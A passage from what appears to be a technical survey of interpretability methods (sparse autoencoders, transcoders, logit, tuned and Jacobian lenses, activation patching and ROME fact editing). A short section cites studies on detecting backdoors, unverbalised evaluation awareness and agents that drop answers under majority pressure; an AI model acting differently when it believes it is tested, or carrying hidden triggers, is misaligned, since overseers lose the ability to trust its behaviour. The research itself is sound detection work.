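Early evidence favoured the residual stream. When Cunningham and colleagues applied their method inside the MLP, many features were dead, meaning never active on any text in the corpus. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active often enough to be scored. Fewer features were dead in the early layers, or when the encoder and decoder used separate matrices.

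This result often applies to a site other than the MLP output. Cunningham and colleagues describe the dictionary's size relative to the number of neurons, which suggests that they trained on the neuron activations n_l rather than the MLP output m_l. Training methods have also improved. For example, Lawson and colleagues added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

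Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, compared the sites directly. Their test has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. For each sentence, they recorded which SAE feature was most active on the word. Ideally, the top feature is the same when the meanings match and different when they don't.

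Minegishi and colleagues compared SAEs on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output at layer 4 of GPT-2 Small by testing them on paired uses of a word. The residual stream and MLP SAEs had higher F1 scores, which combine how often same-meaning pairs share a top feature with how often pairs that share one have the same meaning. The attention SAE had much higher specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. The researchers conclude that attention helps to distinguish a word's meanings.

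Two useless dictionaries show how hard these scores are to interpret:

| Dictionary | Accuracy | F1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same top feature for a given word | 50% | 0.67 | 0 |
| A random top feature each time | 50% | about 0 | about 1 |
| A public SAE for GPT-2 Small | 66% | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The first row follows from the definitions, and Minegishi and colleagues report the other two. A dictionary can get a fairly high F1 by identifying the word and ignoring its meaning. This could easily happen with an early block output, which still carries the token's embedding. The attention dictionary's high specificity could come partly from an unstable top feature. Minegishi and colleagues warn against relying on specificity alone and recommend accuracy or F1 as safer, but the first row shows that F1 has a similar problem.

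The paper also uses the same sparsity penalty, α = 0.05, at all three sites. If activations are 10 times larger, the squared error grows 100 times but the penalty grows only 10 times, so the penalty has a tenth of the weight relative to the error. Unless the activations are rescaled first, the SAE at the site with larger activations will be less sparse. The paper's standard SAE wasn't very sparse anyway, with 531 features active to reconstruct a vector of 768 coordinates.

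In a separate experiment, Minegishi and colleagues compared layers instead of sites. Specificity improved from around layer 6, even though reconstruction error rose with depth. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to how well a dictionary separates meanings, although some of its rise occurs because the residual stream grows.

### What transcoders add

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted to trace features through MLPs in a way that holds for every input. This is difficult with SAEs because thousands of neurons lie between a feature before the MLP and one after it, and the effect of the earlier feature on the later one depends on which neurons are active. An analysis of one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether it does so on other prompts or whether English surnames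 would also activate that later feature.

With transcoders, the direct effect of feature i on feature j in a later layer is a simple product:

```
contribution = c_i × (d_i · e_j)
```

Here c_i is the earlier feature's activation, d_i is the direction it writes, and e_j is the direction that activates the later feature. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. If d_i = (2, 1) and e_j = (1, −1), the dot product is 1, and an activation of 3 contributes 3 to the later feature's input. The formula ignores scaling by normalisation and covers only the direct path at one token. A similar formula handles paths through attention heads.

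Replacing d_i with a token's embedding gives that token's direct effect on a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 Small's first MLP, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for Polish and similar surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues found these tokens without running the model on any text.

Paulo and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. They also introduced skip transcoders, which add a linear map from input to output so that the sparse features don't have to reproduce the linear part of the MLP's behaviour:

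```
f(x) = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2
```

The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge which of 100 passages activated the feature (50 did). The table gives the accuracy of these judgements and the increase in the original model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the MLP output. All results use 32 active features.

| Model | Accuracy, SAE | Accuracy, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
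|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder did better on both measures in every model. An ordinary transcoder on Pythia-160M was also easier to explain than the SAE, at 78.7%, but it raised the loss slightly more, by 1.23%. The improvement in loss therefore comes from the skip connection, and Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting that linear map to future work.

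The difference in accuracy may partly reflect where the features get their input. A transcoder's features respond to the MLP's input, while the SAE's respond to the MLP's output, and it may be easier to describe from text what activates an MLP than what it outputs. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing a transcoder with an SAE trained on the MLP's input. In Pythia-410M, the model they used, that input is a normalised copy of the previous layer's block output. They judged 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's interpretable, a difference that could easily be chance.

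Paulo and colleagues did not score an SAE trained on the block output, so their results don't show that stream features are harder to interpret. Also, when a score is based on a written explanation, a low score may mean that the explanation is bad, not that the feature is hard to understand. Paulo and Belrose (2025) set out to avoid this problem in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*.

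The true features of ordinary models are unknown, so Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a model whose features are known. It is a five-layer transformer trained on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at a time, so every MLP output is a sum of eight known vectors. They trained a transcoder and an MLP-output SAE on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time.

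The transcoder's normalised error was 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's true output vector and the most similar feature direction was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder still did better with 4 or 16 active features and when compared with two other SAE designs.

This test suits the transcoder unusually well because the model's MLP has the same form as the transcoder, down to the number of active units. A transcoder could in principle copy the MLP perfectly, but the trained one recovered the true directions only approximately. The result shows that transcoders recover a sparse computation better than output SAEs do when one exists, but not that the MLPs in ordinary models are sparse in this way.

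### Dictionaries that span several layers

Separate transcoders can still repeat a feature. If the MLPs in layers 5 to 8 all strengthen the same direction, each transcoder will have its own version, and a diagram of the computation will show a chain of four features where one would do. Researchers at Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders to merge such chains. A feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

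```
m̂_l = D_(1→l) c_1 + D_(2→l) c_2 + ... + D_(l→l) c_l
```

Here c_k holds the activations of the features that take their input at layer k, and the matrix D_(k→l) gives the directions they write at layer l. (The formula omits the bias.)

The merged description is shorter but can misstate where a computation happens. In the real model, layer 8's MLP computes its output from its own input. A cross-layer transcoder may attribute that output to a feature that takes its input at layer 5, as if layers 6 to 8 had only passed it along.

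A crosscoder merges repeated features at the stream instead. It takes activations from several layers at once and uses a single set of feature activations to rebuild all of them:

```
c   = ReLU(E_1 h_1 + E_2 h_2 + ... + E_L h_L + b)
ĥ_l = D_l c + b_l
```

One feature can then represent French text at every layer, with a separate direction in each. A single feature can also represent a concept spread across several layers, which a dictionary for one layer would capture only in part.

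Lawson and colleagues first tried a similar design that joined the vectors from all layers into one, but they abandoned it. That design has no separate feature activations for each layer, so it can't show a feature switching on or off as a token passes through the model. They also doubted that one set of features should describe a token at every depth, since attention changes what the token's vector contains.

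Attribution graphs, which Anthropic published in 2025, use cross-layer transcoders to map how a model arrives at a particular output. The method replaces each MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction plus an error term equal to the difference from the recorded value. It holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can split each feature's input into contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The residual stream carries these contributions but has no features of its own in the graph, so a write to the stream appears once, when it happens, rather than at every layer that carries it. The graph doesn't explain the attention patterns themselves, and nobody has interpreted the error terms, which can account for a substantial part of the influence on the output.

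Training dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use published ones. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides SAEs for the block output, MLP output and attention output of Gemma 2. Its MLP dictionaries take the normalised MLP output as input, not the raw output of the `mlp` module. Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3, also includes transcoders and cross-layer transcoders.

In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) used published stream SAEs, including Gemma Scope's, to study why training on unfamiliar facts makes models answer more questions wrongly. They looked for features whose activation rose or fell steadily as the share of unfamiliar facts increased. They recorded only the middle layer's stream, which can show that a feature has changed by that depth but not which earlier attention or MLP sublayer caused the change.

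### Equal scores can hide unequal errors

Researchers often report reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained:

```
FVU = average of ||x - x̂||² / average of ||x - mean||²
```

Lawson and colleagues used this measure because the stream's length differs between layers. With plain squared error, their shared SAE would have concentrated on the layers with the longest vectors. But dividing by the variance also hides how large the errors are. Suppose that the block output typically lies 100 units from its mean and the MLP output 10 units from its own, and that both dictionaries leave 10% unexplained:

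| | Block output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 10,000 | 100 |
| Unexplained fraction | 10% | 10% |
| Average squared error | 1,000 | 10 |
| Typical length of the error | 32 | 3.2 |

The reconstruction error at the block output has about three times the norm of the MLP's output. If the MLP's output is uncorrelated with the rest of the stream, a dictionary for the stream could leave it out and still explain 99% of the variance. A good score at the block output therefore doesn't show that the dictionary has captured what the latest layer added.

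Another common test is to replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure how much the model's loss rises. This is closer to what researchers care about, but it doesn't put the two sites on an equal footing either. Replacing the block output sends everything the token carries through the dictionary. Replacing the MLP output leaves the mid-block stream exact:

```
SAE on the block output:  later layers receive ĥ_l
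SAE on the MLP output:    later layers receive h'_l + m̂_l
```

In the example, the MLP dictionary's error makes up 0.1% of the block output's variance. The stream dictionary would have to explain 99.9% of that variance to introduce an error of the same size.

Published results show a larger loss increase for SAEs on the block output than for SAEs on the MLP output, as expected. For Pythia-160M with 32 active features, Lawson and colleagues report an increase of 0.43 for the block output. Paulo and colleagues report an increase of 1.10% for the MLP output, or about 0.03, since a model of this size has a loss of roughly 3. The two papers used different text and dictionary sizes, and Lawson and colleagues' SAE had to serve every layer, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But the gap would probably be large even with two equally good dictionaries.

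One way to adjust for this is to compare the increase in loss with the increase from removing the activation. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 and either reconstruction raises it to 3.1. If replacing the block output with its mean raises the loss to 10, the stream dictionary has recovered 99% of the lost performance. If replacing the MLP output with its mean raises it to only 3.2, the MLP dictionary has recovered 50%. But the recovered percentage has the opposite bias, because removing the whole stream raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

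Even at a single site, an SAE that leaves less variance unexplained can raise the model's loss more, because some directions matter far more to the model's predictions than their share of the variance suggests. Lawson and colleagues' stream SAE left 21% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, but it raised Gemma's loss by 1.48 and Llama's by 0.35. In Pythia-410M, the transformation that brings layers closer to the final layer's coordinates reduced the unexplained variance from 8.1% to 7.3% but doubled the loss increase, from 0.41 to 0.83.

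The same asymmetry appears in circuits, the small sets of features that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features at the block, MLP and attention outputs, with an error term at each site for whatever the SAE missed. Removing the error terms at the block outputs damaged performance much more than removing those at the MLP and attention outputs. The SAEs at the block outputs may miss more of what matters, but the same result would occur if all the SAEs were equally good, because an error at a block output affects everything the residual stream carries.

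## Reading each site as a token prediction

After training a sparse dictionary, a researcher still has to work out what each feature represents. Using the model's own output step takes less work, because it can turn any vector in the residual stream into a ranked list of tokens. The same step also runs on MLP outputs, but the token scores then mean something different.

### The prediction so far and one layer's push

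At the end of a run, the model normalises the last block output h_L and multiplies it by the output matrix W_U, which has one row u_w for each token w in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. For a model with RMSNorm, after folding its learned scales into W_U:

```
logit_w = u_w · h_L / s(h_L)      where s(h) = root mean square of h's coordinates
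```

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to an earlier block output:

```
logit lens at layer l = softmax(W_U h_l / s(h_l))
```

This is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing.

Direct logit attribution starts from the final logit instead. Since h_L is the embedding plus all the writes, the logit splits into one term for each:

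```
logit_w = [ u_w · h_0 + (u_w · a_1 + u_w · m_1) + ... + (u_w · a_L + u_w · m_L) ] / s(h_L)
```

The term u_w · m_l / s(h_L) is the direct contribution of layer l's MLP to token w's logit. The logit splits into contributions from each write in the same way as the output of a linear probe on the final stream, with the token's row of the output matrix in place of the probe's weights. In a model with LayerNorm, one also subtracts each write's own mean, and the learned shift adds a constant that doesn't come from any write.

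### One divisor for every write

All the terms share the divisor s(h_L), which is computed from the complete final stream. Applying the final normalisation to each MLP output separately is an easy mistake. It divides each output by its own root mean square, so the parts no longer add up to the logit.

Suppose two candidate tokens, A and B, have output rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The stream starts at zero and three MLPs write to it. The final stream is (14, 2). Dividing it by its root mean square, 10, gives logits of 1.4 for A and 0.2 for B, so A's logit is higher by 1.2.

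| Layer | Write | Push for A minus push for B | Divided by 10 (correct) | Divided by the write's own root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 3) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Total | (14, 2) | 12 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

The mistake reverses the ranking of the layers. Normalising a write by itself discards its length, so layer 3's write ranks first because it points straight from B to A, even though it is short.

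The steps of a logit-lens curve don't give the layers' contributions either. The block outputs here are (9, 3), (13, 3) and (14, 2), and the logit lens puts A ahead by 0.89, 1.06 and 1.20. The curve therefore rises by 0.89, 0.17 and 0.14, whereas the correct contributions are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. They differ because the logit lens divides each block output by its own root mean square. Dividing all three outputs by the last one's root mean square, 10, puts A ahead by 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, and the steps of this curve match the correct contributions.

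### Removing a write also changes the divisor

Direct logit attribution doesn't give the effect of deleting a write, even if every other write stays the same, because the divisor would change too. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared attribution with this direct effect:

```
direct effect of m_l = W_U h_L / s(h_L)  -  W_U (h_L - m_l) / s(h_L - m_l)
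```

In the example, deleting layer 1's write leaves (5, −1), which has a root mean square of 3.6. A's lead grows from 1.2 to 1.7, even though attribution assigns half of the original lead to layer 1.

A two-dimensional stream exaggerates the problem, since a single write is usually a small part of the total. Even so, Baroni and colleagues found that for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of text, attribution differed from the direct effect by 49% of the effect's average size (95% interval 30% to 66%). They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of the divisor, which slightly reduced performance. In those models the discrepancy is zero because the two formulas become identical.

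The 49% may overstate the problem for many uses. Baroni and colleagues measured the logit of the correct token on its own. Changing the divisor rescales every logit, so part of the discrepancy may be a shift common to all tokens, which softmax ignores. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) reports a better match for individual neurons in one of GPT-2's late MLPs. Attribution gave essentially the same pattern across tokens as direct effects did, and only the magnitudes differed. (That paper calls its attributions "the logit lens", so it is worth checking which of the two methods a paper means by the term.)

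Some MLP neurons act mainly through the divisor. GPT-2's last MLP contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but affect all logits almost equally. They make the stream longer, which shrinks the gaps between logits after normalisation. If a write doubled the stream's root mean square without pointing towards or away from either token, A's lead in the example would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, but direct logit attribution would assign that write zero contribution. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the loss rose in the original model but did not change in the version with a constant divisor.

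### Whole MLP outputs and single neurons

Reading MLPs in terms of tokens owes much to Geva, Caciularu and colleagues' *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022). They multiply each neuron's output vector by the output matrix, which ranks the vocabulary by how strongly that neuron promotes each token. One neuron in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top of its list.

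Geva and colleagues took ten random neurons from each layer of GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens. The table gives the percentage of tokens that fitted a pattern. For neurons and whole MLP outputs, it leaves out patterns made up of punctuation and very common words.

| Vector | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
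| One neuron's output vector | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vector | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole MLP output | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The students found patterns even in random vectors, so the raw percentages overstate the method's success. Single neurons still did clearly better than chance, but whole MLP outputs did not. Counting punctuation and common words raises the figures for whole outputs to 39.4% and 46%, but those patterns are of little help in understanding what an MLP contributes. The list of top tokens for a whole MLP output is therefore often uninformative, even though the output's direct contribution to a chosen token's logit is well defined.

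Geva and colleagues also argue that MLPs work by promoting tokens rather than eliminating them. In a larger GPT-2, they looked at tokens that an MLP moved to the top of the logit lens's ranking and that stayed there until the last layer. The MLP's ten most active neurons gave these tokens an average score of 1.3, and the highest of the ten scores averaged 8.5. Tokens that lost the top place got an average score of 0.1, so they seem to have lost it mainly because the MLP promoted other tokens.

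An intervention also provides causal evidence that the lists are meaningful. Strongly activating ten neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" cut toxic completions from 58.5% to 30.8%, but also made the model somewhat worse at predicting text.

Geva and colleagues leave the normalisation out of their formulas, though they report that their findings hold with it. Another objection, from Yu (2023), is that a positive score for a token needn't raise its probability. For example, adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. Starting from logits of (1, 2, 3), a write that adds (1, 4, 5) raises the third token's probability from 67% to 88%, while one that adds (4, 1, 5) raises it to 95%. Both add 5 to the third token's logit, so the difference comes from what they add to the other two.

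Yu also warns against judging a layer by how much it raises a token's probability, because this understates early layers. With only two tokens, moving the gap between their logits from −4 to −2 raises the probability from 2% to 12%, but moving it from −1 to 1 raises it from 27% to 73%. Yu recommends the gain in log probability, but in this example that is 1.9 for the first change and 1.0 for the second, so it overstates early layers instead. The logit gap changes by 2 in both cases, but using it requires choosing a second token to compare with, and the ranking of layers can depend on that choice.

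### Writes that later layers erase

If one layer writes a vector and a later layer removes it, direct logit attribution gives both layers large contributions with opposite signs. Anyone who looks only at the earlier layer will think it matters to the prediction. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model.

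Janiak and colleagues measured how much of a component's output b remains in the residual stream h with the ratio h · b / ||b||², which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the first two layers and fell to 0.12 after attention in the third. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the first-layer head's output. When the researchers removed that output from the input to those six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were responding to that output.

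They then wrote four prompts for which attribution gave the first head a substantial role. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". When they fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead, its contribution stayed the same, while the contributions of four other heads changed greatly. This suggests that the first head had not worked out the completion from the prompt.

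Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. The test shows something slightly weaker: the head's effect on the logit doesn't depend on the prompt, but a constant effect still changes the logit. Across ordinary text, the erasing heads removed about 61% of the head's apparent contribution on average, so some of it may survive.

The writer and the erasers here are all attention heads in one small model, but the arithmetic is the same for MLPs. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which cancels constant pushes, and checking the results with activation patching. It also helps to add the contributions of a write and its suspected erasers. The logit lens shows the net result after the erasure, but at block outputs between the write and its erasure, it still counts the write as part of the prediction.

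### When later layers move the information

Both methods read a vector as if it were already in the form that the output matrix uses. This is reasonable near the end of the model, but earlier layers may store information in directions that later layers translate.

Take tokens A and B again, and suppose that layer 1's MLP writes (0, 3). Layer 2's MLP moves whatever is in the second coordinate to the first, so it writes (3, −3). The final stream is (3, 0) and the model predicts A.

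| | Logits for A and B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens after layer 1 | 0 and 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Logit lens after layer 2 | 1.4 and 0 | 1.4 |
| Direct attribution, layer 1's MLP | 0 and 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Direct attribution, layer 2's MLP | 1.4 and −1.4 | 2.8 |

The logit lens gives the wrong token after layer 1. Layer 2 would have had nothing to move without layer 1's write, yet attribution makes layer 1 appear to hinder the prediction of A. Attribution leaves out such indirect effects, as does splitting a probe's score, but activation patching can measure them.

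Indirect effects through later layers can matter a lot for early MLPs. In a 16-layer model completing "The capital of France is", Yu found that the neurons with the largest direct contributions to "Paris" were mostly in layers 11 to 13, while the neurons that did most to activate later neurons were mostly in layers 0 to 3. A ranking by direct attribution would miss most of these early neurons.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early correction for the change of coordinates. It adds a learned map for each layer:

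```
tuned lens at layer l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))
```

Training adjusts the matrix A_l and the vector b_l so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the example, the learned mapping could associate a large second coordinate after layer 1 with A.

This objective can hide intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested the tuned lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". From 38% of the way through the model, the tuned lens gave "red", and other tokens ranked above "Mars". In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b_l, which is the same for every input.

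### The J-lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as an alternative. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in one vector changes another. The J-lens averages the Jacobians from layer l's stream at position t to the final stream at that position and every later one:

```
J_l = average over prompts, t and t' ≥ t of  ∂h_final(t') / ∂h_l(t)

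J-lens at layer l = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))
```

The J-lens reduces to the logit lens when J_l is the identity matrix. In the two-layer example, a stream of (x_1, x_2) after layer 1 becomes (x_1 + x_2, 0) in the final stream. The Jacobian therefore maps (0, 3) to (3, 0), and the J-lens correctly gives A after layer 1.

Because the J-lens's average includes later positions, its top tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce now or later, not a forecast of the next token. Through most of the network, the J-lens predicted the next token worse than even the logit lens. But on the Mars prompt, it gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the logit lens gave meaningless fragments until 58% of the way through the network.

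The researchers also tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered these steps best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens is at a disadvantage on these prompts because it is trained to predict the output. It is still the better choice for finding how early the final answer becomes predictable.

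The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit and tuned lenses as of little use for interventions. However, the J-lens paper found that, on prompts with several reasoning steps, removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction for an intermediate result changed the output distribution about half as much as removing the J-lens direction.

The J-lens can only identify concepts that have a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues can't tell whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. Even in the middle layers, the few dozen J-lens directions active at a time explained at most 10% of the residual stream's variance beyond what random directions explained.

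The final normalisation also complicates the J-lens, which averages effects on the final stream. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that this is not the same as averaging effects on the logits, because the normalisation's effect depends on the context.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) examines why an average Jacobian works as a readout. If a layer's activations were Gaussian, then by Stein's lemma the average Jacobian would equal the matrix that best predicts the final stream by least squares. Causal and correlational maps to the final stream would then be the same, although Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues contrast their causal lens with the tuned lens, which relies on correlations. Real activations are not Gaussian, and massive activations are an obvious reason to expect large departures from a Gaussian in some models.

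### What researchers have read with it

Most uses so far look for something the model represents but doesn't write. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied language-model agents that abandon their answer when a majority disagrees, and found that they still represent the premise behind the original answer. It measured how often the premise's key entity ranked among the top 100 tokens at the last token of the prompt, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity. The top 100 is a lenient threshold, but the control corrects for that. As with a probe, the result shows only that the premise is decodable.

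*U-Space* (2026) reads uncertainty in this way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether J-lens probabilities for certain groups of words can reveal that a model is treating a task as a test without saying so. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) applies the method to Mamba models, which have a residual stream but use recurrent states instead of attention.

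Two precautions in these studies are worth copying. Searching every layer for the most striking word makes it easy to find one by chance, so *U-Space* fixes its layer in advance at two thirds of the model's depth, and *Silent Dissent* pre-registers a range of layers. *Silent Dissent* also refits its main lens for Gemma, because the published one came from the base model rather than the instruction-tuned version under study. Refitting takes fairly little compute, since a J-lens averaged over only ten prompts did better than the other two lenses in Sonnet 4.5.

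### Applying the J-lens to an MLP output

These studies apply the J-lens to the residual stream, but it also works on a single write. Multiplication by J_l is linear, so the reading of a block output splits into the part that was there before the MLP and the part that the MLP added:

```
J_l h_l = J_l h'_l + J_l m_l
```

As with direct attribution, both parts need the same divisor, which here is the root mean square of J_l h_l. The term J_l m_l estimates the MLP's effect on the final stream, including what later layers typically do with its output, which direct attribution leaves out. The estimate uses an average over many contexts, so it can be wrong for any particular prompt.

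These estimates can't be added up across layers. In the two-layer example, the J-lens turns layer 1's write into (3, 0), which is already the whole final stream. Layer 2's write stays (3, −3) because no later layer changes it. The sum is (6, −3), which counts layer 2's write twice, once as an effect of layer 1's write and once on its own. Direct attribution avoids this double counting by excluding layer 2's response from layer 1's contribution.

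## Changing activations at each site

The J-lens estimates an activation's effect from an average over many contexts. To measure the effect in a particular run, researchers change the activation and let the model compute everything after it. In activation patching, the new value comes from another run. For example, researchers might run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save an activation, and insert it while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the saved activation carried enough information to change the answer.

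### What a patch replaces

Call the run that supplies the activation the donor, and the run that receives it the recipient. Patching one token at layer l gives that token one of these block outputs:

```
patch the block output:  h_l = h_l(donor)

patch the MLP output:    h_l = h'_l(recipient) + m_l(donor)
                             = h_l(recipient) + [m_l(donor) - m_l(recipient)]
```

A patch at the block output replaces the sum of the token's embedding and every attention and MLP output up to that layer, which is 41 terms at layer 20. A patch at the MLP output replaces only one of those terms. Setting an activation to zero differs between the two sites in the same way, which is why zeroing a layer did much more damage in X-VLA than in SmolVLA.

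In the donor run, the MLP computed its output from the donor's residual stream. If patching that output into the recipient run changes the answer, the output carries the relevant information, but the same MLP might not have produced it from the recipient's stream.

### Patching every token at once

The layers after layer l compute only from layer l's block outputs. If we patch these outputs at every token, the rest of the run matches the donor's run exactly, as long as both prompts have the same number of tokens. This is true at every layer of every model, so we can't use it to tell where a computation happens. Patching only the last token's block output after the last layer also reproduces the donor's prediction, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone.

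A block-output experiment is mainly useful for showing which tokens are enough to change the answer at each layer. Suppose patching only the last token of the landmark's name changes the answer up to layer 15, and patching only the last token of the prompt changes it from layer 25 onward. Then the information that decides the answer must move from the landmark's name to the end of the prompt between those layers.

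A patch with no effect is harder to interpret. If attention has already copied information about the landmark's name to the last token's position at layer 10, patching the name's position at layer 16 may not change the answer, even though the answer depends on the name.

Unlike patching the whole residual stream after a layer, patching one layer's MLP output at every token leaves the recipient's embeddings and all its other writes to the stream in place.

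### Why one MLP patch often does little

Suppose ten MLPs write at the last token, and nothing else affects the logit gap between "Paris" and "Rome". Each MLP shifts the gap by 1, towards Paris when the prompt names the Eiffel Tower and towards Rome when it names the Colosseum. The Colosseum run then ends with Rome ahead by 10.

| Patched from the Eiffel Tower run | Paris's lead | Probability of "Paris" |
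|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 | 0.005% |
| One MLP output | −8 | 0.03% |
| Six MLP outputs | 2 | 88% |
| Block output after all ten | 10 | nearly 100% |

Each MLP contributes a tenth of the effect, but patching any one of them hardly changes the probability. The contribution is easier to see in the logit gap, which one patch changes by 2 out of a possible 20. Because patching one layer can have so little effect on the probability, researchers often patch or remove several neighbouring layers together. Hackett and colleagues, for example, removed writes from the Molmo models three layers at a time. However, the result can't then be attributed to a single layer.

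In a real transformer, patching an early MLP's output also changes the input to later MLPs, which may amplify or counteract the change.

### Where GPT-2 XL recalls facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching at both sites to study how GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They called their method causal tracing. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle") in 1,000 statements that the model completed correctly, which lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored selected activations to their values from the undisturbed run and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

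Restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect, so the outputs of ten consecutive layers were restored at a time. In the residual stream, restoring one vector was enough to produce a non-negligible effect.

| Restored activations | Token | Layer with the largest effect | Gain in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block output | last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
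| Ten MLP outputs | last of the subject | window around 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | last of the subject | – | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | last of the prompt | window around 32 | 8.0 |

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

The peak at layer 15 comes from restoring the stream, which contains everything written up to that point, while the peak at layer 17 comes from restoring a window of MLPs from layers 13 to 22. The curves therefore can't show that the stream holds the fact two layers before the MLPs write it. The relative heights of the peaks are also uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives an average probability of 15.0% after restoring the stream at layer 15. That would be a gain of only 6.5 points, about the same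 as for the MLP window.

Meng and colleagues got better evidence about the MLPs by again restoring the block output at one token, while holding that token's later MLP outputs at their values from the noisy run. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding attention outputs at their noisy values did not produce this difference. So the early stream contains the information the model needs to identify the subject, but the middle MLPs have to process that information before it can help with the answer.

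These are averages, and individual facts differ. For "Windows Media Player", the important token was "Windows" instead of the last one. Picking the best MLP window for each fact separately raised the average probability to 23.6%, close to the original 27.0%. Choosing the best of many windows after seeing the results inflates that number somewhat.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used their finding to design ROME, a method for changing a fact by editing one MLP. It takes the neuron activations k that the subject produces at its last token, averaged over several contexts. It then searches for an MLP output v that makes the model give the new answer, and changes the output matrix so that k produces v:

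```
W_new = W_out + Λ (C⁻¹ k)^T        with Λ chosen so that  W_new k = v
```

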